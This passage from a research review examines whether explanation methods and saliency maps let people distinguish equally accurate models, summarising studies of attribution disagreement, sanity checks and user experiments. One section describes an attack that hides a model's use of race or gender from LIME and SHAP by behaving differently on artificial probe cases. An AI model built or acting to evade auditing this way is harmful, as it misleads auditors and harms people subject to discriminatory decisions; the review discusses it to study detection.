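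The scores also depend on the saliency method. Intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers, which process an image in square patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, which scan it with small filters. Bang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to transformers' blocky gradient maps and warn against comparing scores between the two designs.

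In *Is our attention misplaced?*, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) compared two models' explanation maps with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. The maps agreed with the radiologists on 94.7% of pixels for a transformer and 88.1% for a convolutional network. But the transformer was also more accurate (77.4% against 70.4%), and the researchers used a different kind of map for each model, so the gap in agreement may have nothing to do with the evidence each model used. Their measure also counts pixels that both the map and the radiologist left blank as agreement. If a radiologist marks 5% of an image, a blank map scores 95% on this measure, while its intersection over union is 0.

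### Networks of identical design

Three smile classifiers are a small sample. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained many kinds of model several times, changing only details such as the random seed or the order of the training data. For each pair of copies, they computed feature attributions on the same images and trained a simple classifier to identify which copy each attribution came from. This amounts to a forced-choice test with a computer as the participant, and chance performance is 50%. If the classifier's accuracy for copies $a$ and $b$ is $M_{ab}$, then

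$$S_{ab} = 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5|, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} S_{ab}$$

where $S_{ab}$ is the separability of the two copies, $\alpha$ is the number of pairs, and $C$ is the consistency of the explanations. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

Watson and colleagues used two attribution methods. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction by changing features in many combinations. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. The last column of the table shows the classifier's average accuracy, calculated back from consistency.

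| Model and task | Accuracy on the task | Attribution method | Consistency | Accuracy at telling copies apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, handwritten digits | 94.1% | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.0% | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | 75.7% | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | 75.7% | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 92% |

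The X-ray networks are a medical example of models with similar accuracy but different attributions. They were used to detect oedema, an excess of fluid, in a collection of 77,483 images, and the standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 1.1 percentage points. On three randomly chosen X-rays, the SHAP maps of two copies differed partly in the lungs and heart and partly in the background, where there is nothing to diagnose. Watson and colleagues suspect that each copy had learned a different mixture of sound evidence and accidental correlations.

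The researchers also checked whether poor explanations, rather than different models, could account for the results. Two standard measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). In the digit networks, the final layers of different copies were very similar but the middle layers were not, which would explain how the copies reached similar answers in different ways.

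The accuracy figures for telling copies apart may be too high, because Watson and colleagues describe them as training accuracy, and a classifier with one weight for every pixel can fit quirks of its training examples. The support vector machine is a weak control for this because its training problem has a single best solution, so reshuffling the data produces almost the same model. Even if the figures are right, a classifier that uses thousands of pixels at once can pick up differences much too small and scattered for a radiologist to see.

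Some disagreement between equally good models may disappear with more training data. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, compared the SHAP values of the three best models on each of five datasets, including heart-disease and diabetes records. The explanations varied widely when the models had learned from fewer than 128 cases, and converged as the number grew. The researchers picked the models by rank, without requiring their performance to fall within a stated tolerance, and models trained on so few cases may predict poorly. They also did not test neural networks, and Watson's X-ray networks had distinct explanations despite a much larger dataset.

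### Different methods, one model

Two explanations can differ even when the model is the same. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows four explanations of a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. A gradient method ranked a score for family history highest. SHAP ranked glucose highest and counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the case, counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes. Integrated Gradients matched LIME on glucose and body mass index, but highlighted blood pressure where LIME had highlighted insulin. A doctor who saw SHAP values for one model and LIME values for another might conclude that the models treated body mass index differently when only the explanation method had changed.

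Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 American data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Most had in mind differences in the top features, their order or their signs. Only one thought the raw scores of different methods were comparable. To measure the first kind of conflict, the researchers defined feature agreement as the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

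$$FA = \frac{|top_k(E_a) \cap top_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If the three features that LIME and Integrated Gradients picked out for the diabetic patient are each method's top three, their agreement is two-thirds.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The participants were machine-learning experts, and a radiologist would presumably find the choice no easier.

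Using one method throughout removes this source of confusion, but the chosen method may still be wrong. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree about them less, which means a developer can produce agreement on purpose.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

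Some saliency maps look much the same whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back towards the input, and recomputing the maps at each stage. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change substantially.

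Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces influence back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Neither of these two methods could distinguish a working network from a ruined one in that experiment, so they would be of little use for telling apart two working networks with the same accuracy.

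Integrated Gradients maps can differ in ways that a computer easily detects but a person might not. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible even after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values. The researchers judged the maps' appearance themselves and did not test participants. However, the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with signs taken into account, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Watson's classifier may therefore have been able to identify X-ray networks from Integrated Gradients maps that would look alike to a radiologist.

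Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of each digit, so they looked like plausible explanations even though the networks had learned nothing about digits. Some saliency maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model.

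Later work qualified these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, with some models trained to label one object and some the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and even Guided Backpropagation passed. Maps may therefore be better at revealing a difference when two models use evidence in separate places, such as a hospital marker and a lung, than when they use different aspects of the same object.

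Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that failing the check with one network and one task doesn't show that a method is always insensitive to the model. Passing is also limited evidence, because a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless uses the check to support the claim that a new model's maps show what the model sees.

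### Hiding the use of a protected attribute

A developer can also make explanations misleading on purpose. LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction by altering the case and recording how the output changes, and many of the altered cases are unlike any real one. An altered loan application might combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment. In 2019, Slack and colleagues published an attack that exploits this. The developer builds a model that decides by race or gender when a case looks real, and by some harmless feature when it looks artificial. Because LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial cases, they rank the harmless feature as the most important.

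Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that the manipulated model makes the same predictions about real people as an openly discriminatory one, and for the same reason. Both therefore belong to the same Rashomon set. An auditor who compared their explanations would find a difference that doesn't exist when the models are applied to real people. The attack could also give a discriminatory model the same explanations as an equally accurate model that actually relies on the harmless feature.

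### Why scoring against one ideal answer hides differences

Anyone comparing models through explanations therefore needs to check the explanations first. Researchers have often done this badly. A survey cited by Rawal and colleagues found that, of about 300 papers proposing explanation methods, one in three evaluated them only with anecdotal evidence and one in seven included a user study.

Rawal and colleagues set out three principles for scoring explanations. "Local contextualization" means that the score must allow the best explanation to differ from case to case, since a model may use different evidence for different cases. "Model relativism" means that the score must also allow the best explanation to differ from model to model. "On-manifold evaluation" means that the score should count only the model's behaviour on realistic cases, not artificial ones.

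Many existing scores compare an explanation with an ideal answer and so violate model relativism. Suppose a model computes $0.7X_1 + 0.3X_2$, and the ideal explanation gives the two features importances of 0.7 and 0.3. The usual measures, including feature agreement, depend only on which features rank highest, their order and their signs. Every explanation therefore keeps the same score if the model changes to $0.5X_1 + 0.3X_2$, to $0.99X_1 + 0.01X_2$, where the first feature has 99 times the weight of the second, or to $0.99X_1 + 0.98X_2$, where the weights are nearly equal.

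With images, researchers often treat the region a person would mark as the ideal answer, whichever model they are explaining. If a developer chose a saliency method for the three smile classifiers by how often its maps fell on the mouth, a method that highlighted the mouth for all three would win, and the developer would not learn that model B relies on the nose. Bang and colleagues instead assume that the saliency method is faithful and use human-marked regions to score the model. But they can't tell from a low score alone whether the model used the wrong evidence or the map misrepresented the model.

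### Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the model

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE that needs no ideal answer. It rests on the idea that the features an explanation calls important should be enough to predict what the model does. For each case, the procedure

1. takes the $n$ features to which the explanation gives the most weight, whether positive or negative;
2. ignores all the other features and finds the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar on those $n$;
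3. uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the original case.

The score is the share of the $\nu$ cases in the dataset for which the guess $\hat{y}_i$ matches the prediction of the model $m$:

$$AXE = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{\nu}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)]$$

The procedure finds neighbours separately for each case because the important features may differ between cases. Its target is the model's predictions rather than the true answers, so an explanation can score well even if the model is wrong.

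In an artificial example, cases form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts "yes" whenever the first feature is positive. For a case at (2, 2), an explanation that correctly identifies the first feature leads to neighbours that are all "yes" and scores about 1, while one that identifies the second feature leads to an even mix of "yes" and "no" and scores about 0.5. For the diabetic patient, with four features and five neighbours, the gradient explanation scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. These scores appear to correspond to two, three, four and five neighbours out of five, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients may be due to one person in the dataset.

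The main test used the attack on LIME and SHAP. Rawal and colleagues built ten manipulated models from data on credit, reoffending and crime. They then used AXE to score true explanations, which named the protected attribute, and false ones, which named a foil. The true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1 and the false ones between 0.68 and 0.765, so AXE ranked them correctly for all ten models. Two older measures failed for three and seven of the ten. These measures alter the important or the unimportant features and record how much the output changes. Like LIME and SHAP, they depend on artificial cases, so the attack also works on them.

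This was an easier test than most audits would be. Each manipulated model relied on a single feature to classify real cases, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves, with one important feature in each. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, which is not quite the same as whether the model uses it. If postcode closely tracked race in the data, an explanation naming postcode would score nearly as well as one naming race. The experiments covered only tabular data and yes-or-no predictions, and they involved no human participants.

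AXE is also limited in its ability to tell two models apart, because its score depends only on the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanation. If two models make the same predictions on every case in the dataset, any given explanation gets the same score for both, however differently they work inside. Even if AXE could be applied to images, "the marker" and "the lungs" would score equally well as explanations of either model if the hospital marker appeared on exactly the X-rays that show pneumonia.

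## Experiments in which people compare models through explanations

Two models with the same accuracy can produce different explanations, but this helps experts only if they notice the difference and interpret it correctly. To test whether people can do this, researchers usually show participants explanations from two models and ask which model is better. When participants must choose one, a score well above 50% shows that they learned something about the models' quality from what they saw.

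### Choosing between two text classifiers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers trained two support vector machines to decide whether a message came from a newsgroup (an early kind of online forum) about Christianity or one about atheism. Messages in this collection contain clues unrelated to religion, such as authors' names and header information. One classifier learned from the original messages, and the other from a copy with many of these clues removed by hand. The researchers tested both on held-out messages from the same collection and on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

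| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the usual test would pick the classifier trained on the original messages, which scored 5.4 points higher on that test but 11.7 points lower on the web pages.

The participants were crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each looked at six messages, with up to six influential words marked for each classifier, and picked the classifier that would perform better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. They also compared two ways of choosing the six messages, which made four conditions with 100 participants each.

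One way was to choose messages at random. The other, called submodular pick, looks for a small set of messages whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation for message $i$, the importance of the word and the coverage of a set of messages $V$ are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\exists i \in V : W_{ij} > 0]\, I_j$$

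A word counts only once, even if it appears in several chosen messages, so a second message with the same influential words adds nothing to coverage. The procedure repeatedly adds the message that raises coverage most until it has enough messages. In the experiment, it alternated between the two classifiers.

Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with selected messages than with random ones. A radiologist who has time for only a few saliency maps would presumably also benefit from careful selection.

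The difference between these classifiers was unusually easy to judge, since nobody needs training to see that a classifier shouldn't recognise atheists by an author's name. In a related experiment, crowdworkers marked words that the worse classifier should stop using. Working from selected messages, they removed an average of 200 words over three rounds, 174 of which had been chosen by at least half of the participants. Participants evidently agreed about which words were irrelevant, so most would have had the same reason to reject the classifier that relied on them.

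In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out that the experiment also had no control condition without explanations and no tests of statistical significance. Some participants might have chosen correctly from the messages and predictions alone.

The same paper does compare models with matched accuracy, but with simulated participants. The researchers planted ten artificial features in a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it helped to predict the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and did not help. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests (collections of decision trees) until they found pairs whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points but whose test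 accuracy differed by at least five. The simulated user marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy, then picked the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features.

Over 800 runs, the program chose the better forest most often when it used LIME with selected reviews. The explanations therefore contained enough information to distinguish models that validation accuracy could not. But the program recognised every bad feature as soon as it appeared, whereas a person would have to work out which features were bad.

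### Judging two networks on images that both got right

*Grad-CAM* (2016; conference version 2017) tests whether people can tell from explanations alone which of two image networks, VGG-16 or AlexNet, is better at recognising everyday objects. VGG-16 was better, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. (Mean average precision summarises how well a network ranks images that contain an object above images that don't.) To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers used only images that both networks had labelled correctly.

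Fifty-four crowdworkers saw one saliency map from each network, together with the label, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with 0 meaning "equally reliable". The researchers varied which network came first, so participants who couldn't tell the networks apart should have averaged about 0. VGG-16 averaged 1.00 ("slightly more reliable") with maps from Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with maps from Guided Grad-CAM.

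This test was better controlled than the one with newsgroup messages, because participants could not identify the better network from the predictions. But the networks were matched only on the images shown, and their scores on the full test differed by almost ten points. The result suggests that people can detect a difference in quality from maps, which is a separate ability from detecting that two equally good networks use different evidence.

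It is also unclear what participants were responding to. In another experiment in the same paper, 43 crowdworkers looked at maps for images that contained two kinds of object, such as a person and a horse, and said which one the map was meant to explain. They were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which is no better than chance, and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. If people could not tell which object a Guided Backpropagation map was meant to explain, their higher reliability ratings for VGG-16 were probably not based on an understanding of its evidence.

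Participants may just have preferred maps that looked cleaner. Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when they replaced a network's weights with random numbers. VGG-16 is deeper than AlexNet and has a different design, which could affect how its maps look regardless of what it had learned. If so, participants would have done much worse with two networks of the same design, such as the copies of the X-ray network that Watson and colleagues compared, but the experiment did not include such a pair.

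### When the weaker model is also plausible

The newsgroup experiment compared a model that relied on obviously irrelevant words with one that mostly did not. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) suspected that this contrast made the task too easy. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, they tested what happens when the weaker model also looks sensible.

The experiment used three models that answer questions by picking out words from a short Wikipedia passage. The strong model was a standard BERT trained for the task. The middling one was a smaller version of BERT, which scored about 20 points lower on F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The poor model had learned to take the last word of the question and pick its first occurrence in the passage. Its F1 was 0.17, compared with 0.79 for the strong model.

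Forty-eight crowdworkers judged 30 examples each. Each example showed the question and passage twice, once for each model, with the words that most influenced that model highlighted. The highlights came from either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The crowdworkers chose the model they thought was likely to perform better. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Models compared | Approximate gap in F1 | Correct choices with plain gradients | Correct choices with Integrated Gradients |
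|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and poor | 62 points | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Strong and middling | 20 points | 0.85 | 0.52 |

With the poor model, both methods worked and the difference between them was not significant. With the middling model, accuracy with Integrated Gradients fell to chance, while accuracy with plain gradients hardly fell (p < 0.001 for the difference between methods). Each condition had about 360 judgements, so the margin of error on the 0.52 is at least five points either way.

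A researcher who had tested only the poor model would have concluded that Integrated Gradients was at least as good as plain gradients for choosing a model. The result also shows that success with one pair of models is weak evidence of success with another. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients could not detect a gap of 20 points, which is very large compared with the gaps between models of similar accuracy.

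González and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the worse model would fail, and sorted the 1,440 replies into categories. When participants compared the strong and middling models using Integrated Gradients, they described the highlighted words as irrelevant in half of their replies, compared with only about 15% when they used plain gradients. The highlights from Integrated Gradients apparently made both models look odd, so participants had no sensible-looking model to choose.

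Integrated Gradients is not necessarily the worse method. González and colleagues note that its highlights might be more faithful to the models, and that an engineer who understands neural networks might be able to use them. Watson and colleagues' classifier could tell copies of an X-ray network apart using their Integrated Gradients maps, so the maps can contain plenty of information about which model produced them, but the crowdworkers may have been unable to interpret it.

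In another experiment by the same team, 123 crowdworkers each tried to predict the answers of one model, either the strong one or the poor one. They saw the model's answer after each prediction, so they could learn from experience. The table shows the share of correct predictions, excluding each participant's first 15 examples.

| Model | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
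| Strong | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Poor | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Participants who saw no explanations rarely discovered the poor model's simple rule. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. González and colleagues attribute this to belief bias, the tendency to judge by prior beliefs rather than by the evidence presented. Explanations helped a great deal, but part of the gain may come from participants reading the answer off the highlighted words, which doesn't require understanding the rule.

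### Participants with machine-learning experience

People who know how models work might understand explanations better than crowdworkers do. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one who had misunderstood the directions, and asked the rest to compare two models meant to detect buses and trains in photographs.

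Im and colleagues trained two copies of the same image network. They trained one on correctly labelled photographs. For the other, they replaced all the photographs of buses and trains with photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so it learned to detect the wrong vehicles. This kind of error can happen when a developer collects images from too broad a category. They chose an extreme case because they reasoned that if saliency maps did not help here, they would be unlikely to help with subtler errors.

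Participants first studied 32 example photographs, along with both models' predictions and confidence. They then answered 15 questions, on which random guessing would average 50%. Three asked which model a company should use at a station given its main goal, such as avoiding false alarms or missed vehicles. The other 12 asked which model was more likely to classify a particular photograph correctly.

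One group saw no explanations. The others saw saliency maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image) or an "oracle". The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules rather than generating them with a real explanation method. For example, they highlighted a vehicle when the model predicted a bus or train and some other object when it did not. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the correct answer, so these maps give a rough upper limit on how much any saliency map could help. For each type of map, one group saw it only with the examples and another saw it with the questions as well.

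| Maps | Accuracy, maps with examples only | Accuracy, maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% (p = 0.074) | 48.9% (p = 0.010) |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% (p = 0.906) | 66.7% (p = 0.875) |
| Oracle | 72.2% (p = 0.518) | 75.6% (p = 0.249) |

Participants without maps scored 67.8%, and each p-value is for a comparison with this group. The significance threshold was 0.0083 because there were six comparisons, and no group's p-value fell below it. The group that saw SmoothGrad maps throughout came closest, and it did worse than the group without maps.

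Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it was also too small to detect fairly large ones. Each group had five to seven people, who gave 75 to 105 answers in total. Even if every answer counted as an independent observation, the maps would have had to raise accuracy by about 20 percentage points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Answers from the same person tend to be correlated, so the improvement would have had to be even larger. SmoothGrad produced both the best and the worst score, 31 points apart, which suggests that a few unusually good or bad participants could have decided a group's result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that maps don't help, but better evidence that even idealised maps don't make the task easy, since people who were shown the answer still got about a quarter of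 the questions wrong.

The participants also described how the models differed. The main difference was that one model reacted to cars, which was mentioned by five of the 12 people with oracle maps (41.7%), one of the six without maps (16.7%) and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM (12.5%). Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people to describe the models. But the benefit appeared only with these idealised oracle maps, and the counts are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p of about 0.6 for the comparison between oracle maps and no maps.

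Participants with real maps often gave confident but conflicting descriptions. Several thought the mislabelled model paid more attention to the background, one thought it looked for large front windows, and another thought it favoured areas of consistent colour. A participant without maps instead used the examples to work out both models' false-alarm and miss rates. This was a sound way to answer most of the questions without an explanation of either model.

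A second task suggests that maps can distract people from simple patterns. The same participants saw partly blurred photographs and predicted whether the blurring would change the correctly trained model's answer. If the model had detected no bus or train in the original, it never detected one after blurring. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Even with such small groups, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 by the same test), although the researchers chose which pattern to count after reading the answers. Accuracy on this task did not differ significantly between the groups.

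Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every image concentrated on reading each map and stopped comparing cases. Seven of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples said they matched new images to similar examples, compared with one of the 18 who saw maps throughout.

Alqaraawi and colleagues had earlier found a small benefit from saliency maps in a larger study of one network. Sixty-four people predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, after looking at 12 similar photographs and the network's results. Those who saw saliency maps with the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). If maps improve people's predictions about one network by only five or six percentage points, they may not help people much to distinguish two networks that usually give the same answer.

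### Models of similar accuracy

None of the experiments so far gave people a choice between models with matched accuracy. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) came closer by using 92 models from one Rashomon set. Each model predicted demand for hired bicycles from the time, the weather and the day of the week, and explained at least 83% of the variation in demand. The paper does not report how far above 83% the best model scored, so their accuracy may not be closely matched.

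These were generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature and sometimes from pairs of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs that the model includes, of which these models had between one and three.

A user can see the whole model as a set of graphs, one for each term. The graphs represent the model exactly because they are the model. The 92 models looked quite different. Some left out wind speed or the day of the week, some had jagged curves and others smooth ones, and some forced demand to move in only one direction as the temperature or wind speed rose.

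The 108 participants had at least two years of management experience and played the part of a manager at a bicycle-hire company. They looked at a series of models and rated how helpful each one was for drawing conclusions about the business. For 53 of them, an algorithm used the ratings to search for a model that suited them, while the other 55 got a model at random. Everyone then wrote down five insights from their final model.

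The 53 people in the personalised group ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues interpret as evidence that users have distinct preferences. However, if each person had been assigned one of the 92 models at random, the group would have ended up with about 40 different models on average. About this much variety would therefore be expected even if the ratings contained no information.

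The researchers also measured how consistent the ratings were. For each person and each setting, such as "leaves out wind speed", they sorted the ratings into positive and negative and calculated $1 - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the split in bits. The result is 0 for an even split and 1 if the ratings are all positive or all negative. They conclude from an average above 0 that users could meaningfully distinguish the models, but someone who liked every model equally would score 1 on every setting without distinguishing any of them. Better evidence is that almost everyone disliked the setting that forced demand to move in one direction as wind speed rose. This agreement is hard to explain unless participants could see something in those graphs.

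Personalisation made no detectable difference to the quality of the insights. On a scale from 0 to 6, the personalised group averaged 1.82 and the other group 1.88 (p = 0.659). Most of the insights only described the graphs, so the task may not have required participants to understand how their model differed from others. Participants were also not asked to compare two models.

### Which saliency maps people prefer

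In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report a blind comparison that includes a pair of networks with closely matched accuracy. They trained three versions of each image network. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to make the network fail. The third had adversarial training and a component that blurs the network's internal representation of the image.

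Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision viewed the gradient maps of all three versions for 20 small pictures. Half of the pictures were clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and half were images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Without knowing which network had produced each map, the students rated from 1 to 5 whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They then saw the three maps side by side and picked the easiest to understand.

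| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Enough information (mean) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Picked as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The two adversarially trained networks differed in accuracy by no more than 0.4 points on both collections, yet the students picked the one with blurring about twice as often. The question had no correct answer, so the result can't be compared with a chance level for detection. But it shows that the maps of similarly accurate networks can look different enough to produce a clear preference. The trust ratings of the two networks differed by only 0.06.

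The students trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on unaltered pictures. It was far less accurate on pictures altered to fool it, scoring 4.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with about 54% for the others. In the experiments with VGG-16 and the newsgroup classifiers, participants preferred the better model. Here, a similar preference for tidy maps would have led the students to choose a model that was less accurate in ordinary use.

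Preferring the tidier maps could still make sense if they were more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest and recording how far the network's accuracy fell. For the gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.20 for ordinary training, 0.23 for adversarial training and 0.24 with blurring, where a higher score means a more faithful map. On Fashion-MNIST they were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23, in the same order. These differences seem small beside the gap in trust. Students complained that the ordinary network's maps were too noisy, but the noise might accurately reflect how that network responds to its input rather than a fault in the explanation.

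### Explanations that change while the recommendations stay the same

Research on model updates controls predictions most strictly. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had crowdworkers make a series of decisions with advice from a model that changed halfway through. Everyone saw the same model and explanations in the first phase. In the second phase, the explanations resembled the old ones more closely for some groups than for others. All groups received the same recommendations in both phases, so the updated models were equally accurate on the cases shown, and only the explanations could account for differences between groups.

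The researchers ran the experiment with two tasks: deciding whether a mushroom was poisonous, which most laypeople know little about, and predicting whether a borrower would default, which they have some idea about. In one version of the loan task, the first explanations conflicted with common knowledge, and the more the updated explanations differed from the first ones, the more they agreed with it. The other version did the reverse. The researchers used a separate pilot study to establish what common knowledge was.

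Participants noticed the changes in both tasks, whether or not they knew much about the subject. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that people can detect a difference between models that give the same advice. However, the changes were easy to see. Wang and Yin list simplified explanations and explicit changes as limitations of the study, and real updates may alter explanations more subtly.

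Although participants noticed the change, there was no reliable evidence that they followed the model's advice more or less often. In the loan task, their stated trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fit their existing beliefs better and fell when the fit was worse. This was partly because the changed explanations led them to think the model had become more or less accurate. Wang and Yin's participants had therefore detected a real difference in the explanations but drawn an unwarranted conclusion about performance. A radiologist might make the same mistake if a hospital replaced one X-ray model with an equally accurate one whose explanation maps looked more like a textbook.

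*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that users often keep trusting a model after an update makes it worse, and describes a broader tendency to assume that updates are improvements.

People may find it harder to notice an update when they have no explanations to compare. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), participants in an online experiment searched for matches to eight historical photographs. Each search randomly used one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, and participants did not know which one they had or whether it had changed. The researchers expected them to notice, partly because the newer model returned fewer results, but participants had difficulty doing so. Comparing this result with Wang and Yin's can't show how much explanations help, because the tasks were different and the two face-recognition models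 were not matched in accuracy.

### Unequal models and few domain experts

The table sets out how closely each comparison matched the models and who took part.

| Study | Participants | Difference in performance | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Should I Trust You?* | Crowdworkers | 5.4 points on the usual test, 11.7 in the other direction on new data | Picked the better model |
| *Grad-CAM* | Crowdworkers | About 10 points overall, none on the images shown | Rated relative reliability |
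| González and colleagues | Crowdworkers | About 20 or 62 points | Picked the better model |
| Im and colleagues | People with machine-learning experience | One model trained on the wrong vehicles | Picked the better model and described the difference |
| Rosenberger and colleagues | People with management experience | All above the same minimum | Rated helpfulness |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Computer-vision students | Up to 0.4 points for one pair, about 10 for the others | Rated maps and picked the clearest |
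| Wang and Yin | Crowdworkers | None on the cases shown | Reported changes, trust and satisfaction |

The experiments that asked a question with a correct answer all compared models of unequal performance. This is partly because asking which model is better has a correct answer only when one of them is. Researchers who used closely matched models asked about preferences or trust instead, which gave no score to compare with chance. Wang and Yin's question about noticing changes avoids this problem, since explanations can change even when accuracy stays the same.

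None of the seven studies tested domain experts on models with matched accuracy. Rosenberger and colleagues came closest, but their participants had general management experience rather than expertise in bicycle hire, and they never had to identify a difference between models. The lack of experts may not matter much for everyday photographs, because almost anyone can recognise a bus and judge whether a map highlights it. It matters more for X-rays, because when two maps highlight different parts of a lung, a radiologist can tell which part is relevant to the diagnosis but a crowdworker cannot.

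Some researchers have studied people who know the domain, but with other aims. Mohanty and colleagues followed ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, for two weeks. The users could openly switch between two face-recognition models, so the researchers examined which model they preferred and why, rather than whether they could notice an unannounced change.

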